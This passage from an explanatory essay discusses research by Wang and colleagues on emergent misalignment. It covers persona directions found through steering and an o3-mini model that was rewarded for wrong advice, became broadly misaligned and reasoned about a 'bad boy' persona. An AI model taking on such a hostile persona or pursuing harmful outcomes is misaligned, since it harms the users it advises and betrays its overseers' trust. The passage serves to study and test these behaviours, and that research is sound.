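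The steering result is only an analogy for reinforcement-learning agents, because the steered models had learned from example answers and not from reward. Wang and colleagues separately trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong advice. It also became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona. They point out that a reward carries much less information than a full example answer, so the model had probably already represented this kind of character. If so, the reward strengthened an existing disposition, much as the Craftax grafts may have strengthened existing reflexes.

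It is also unclear whether a persona is a goal. The direction could represent the kind of speaker, which the network would have learned from novels and online arguments. Changing it would then resemble changing the maze agent's record of where the cheese is. The model would still write whatever fits the speaker, but the speaker would be different. Researchers could test whether the direction sets a goal by steering a model that acts over many steps and checking whether it pursues a harmful outcome by whatever route is available or only sounds hostile.

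Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or fewer. In the reinforcement-learning runs, later versions of the model were more incoherent, so they studied the latest version that gave less than 5% incoherent answers. Coherence is a much lower standard than competence, and a steered model could write fluent sentences after losing its ability to debug a program. Measuring its success on coding problems at each strength of steering would show how far the disposition can change before the skill starts to decline. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, which suggests that the original disposition was easy to recover. But fine-tuning can alter the whole network, so this doesn't show that the disposition is encoded in a separate part of it.
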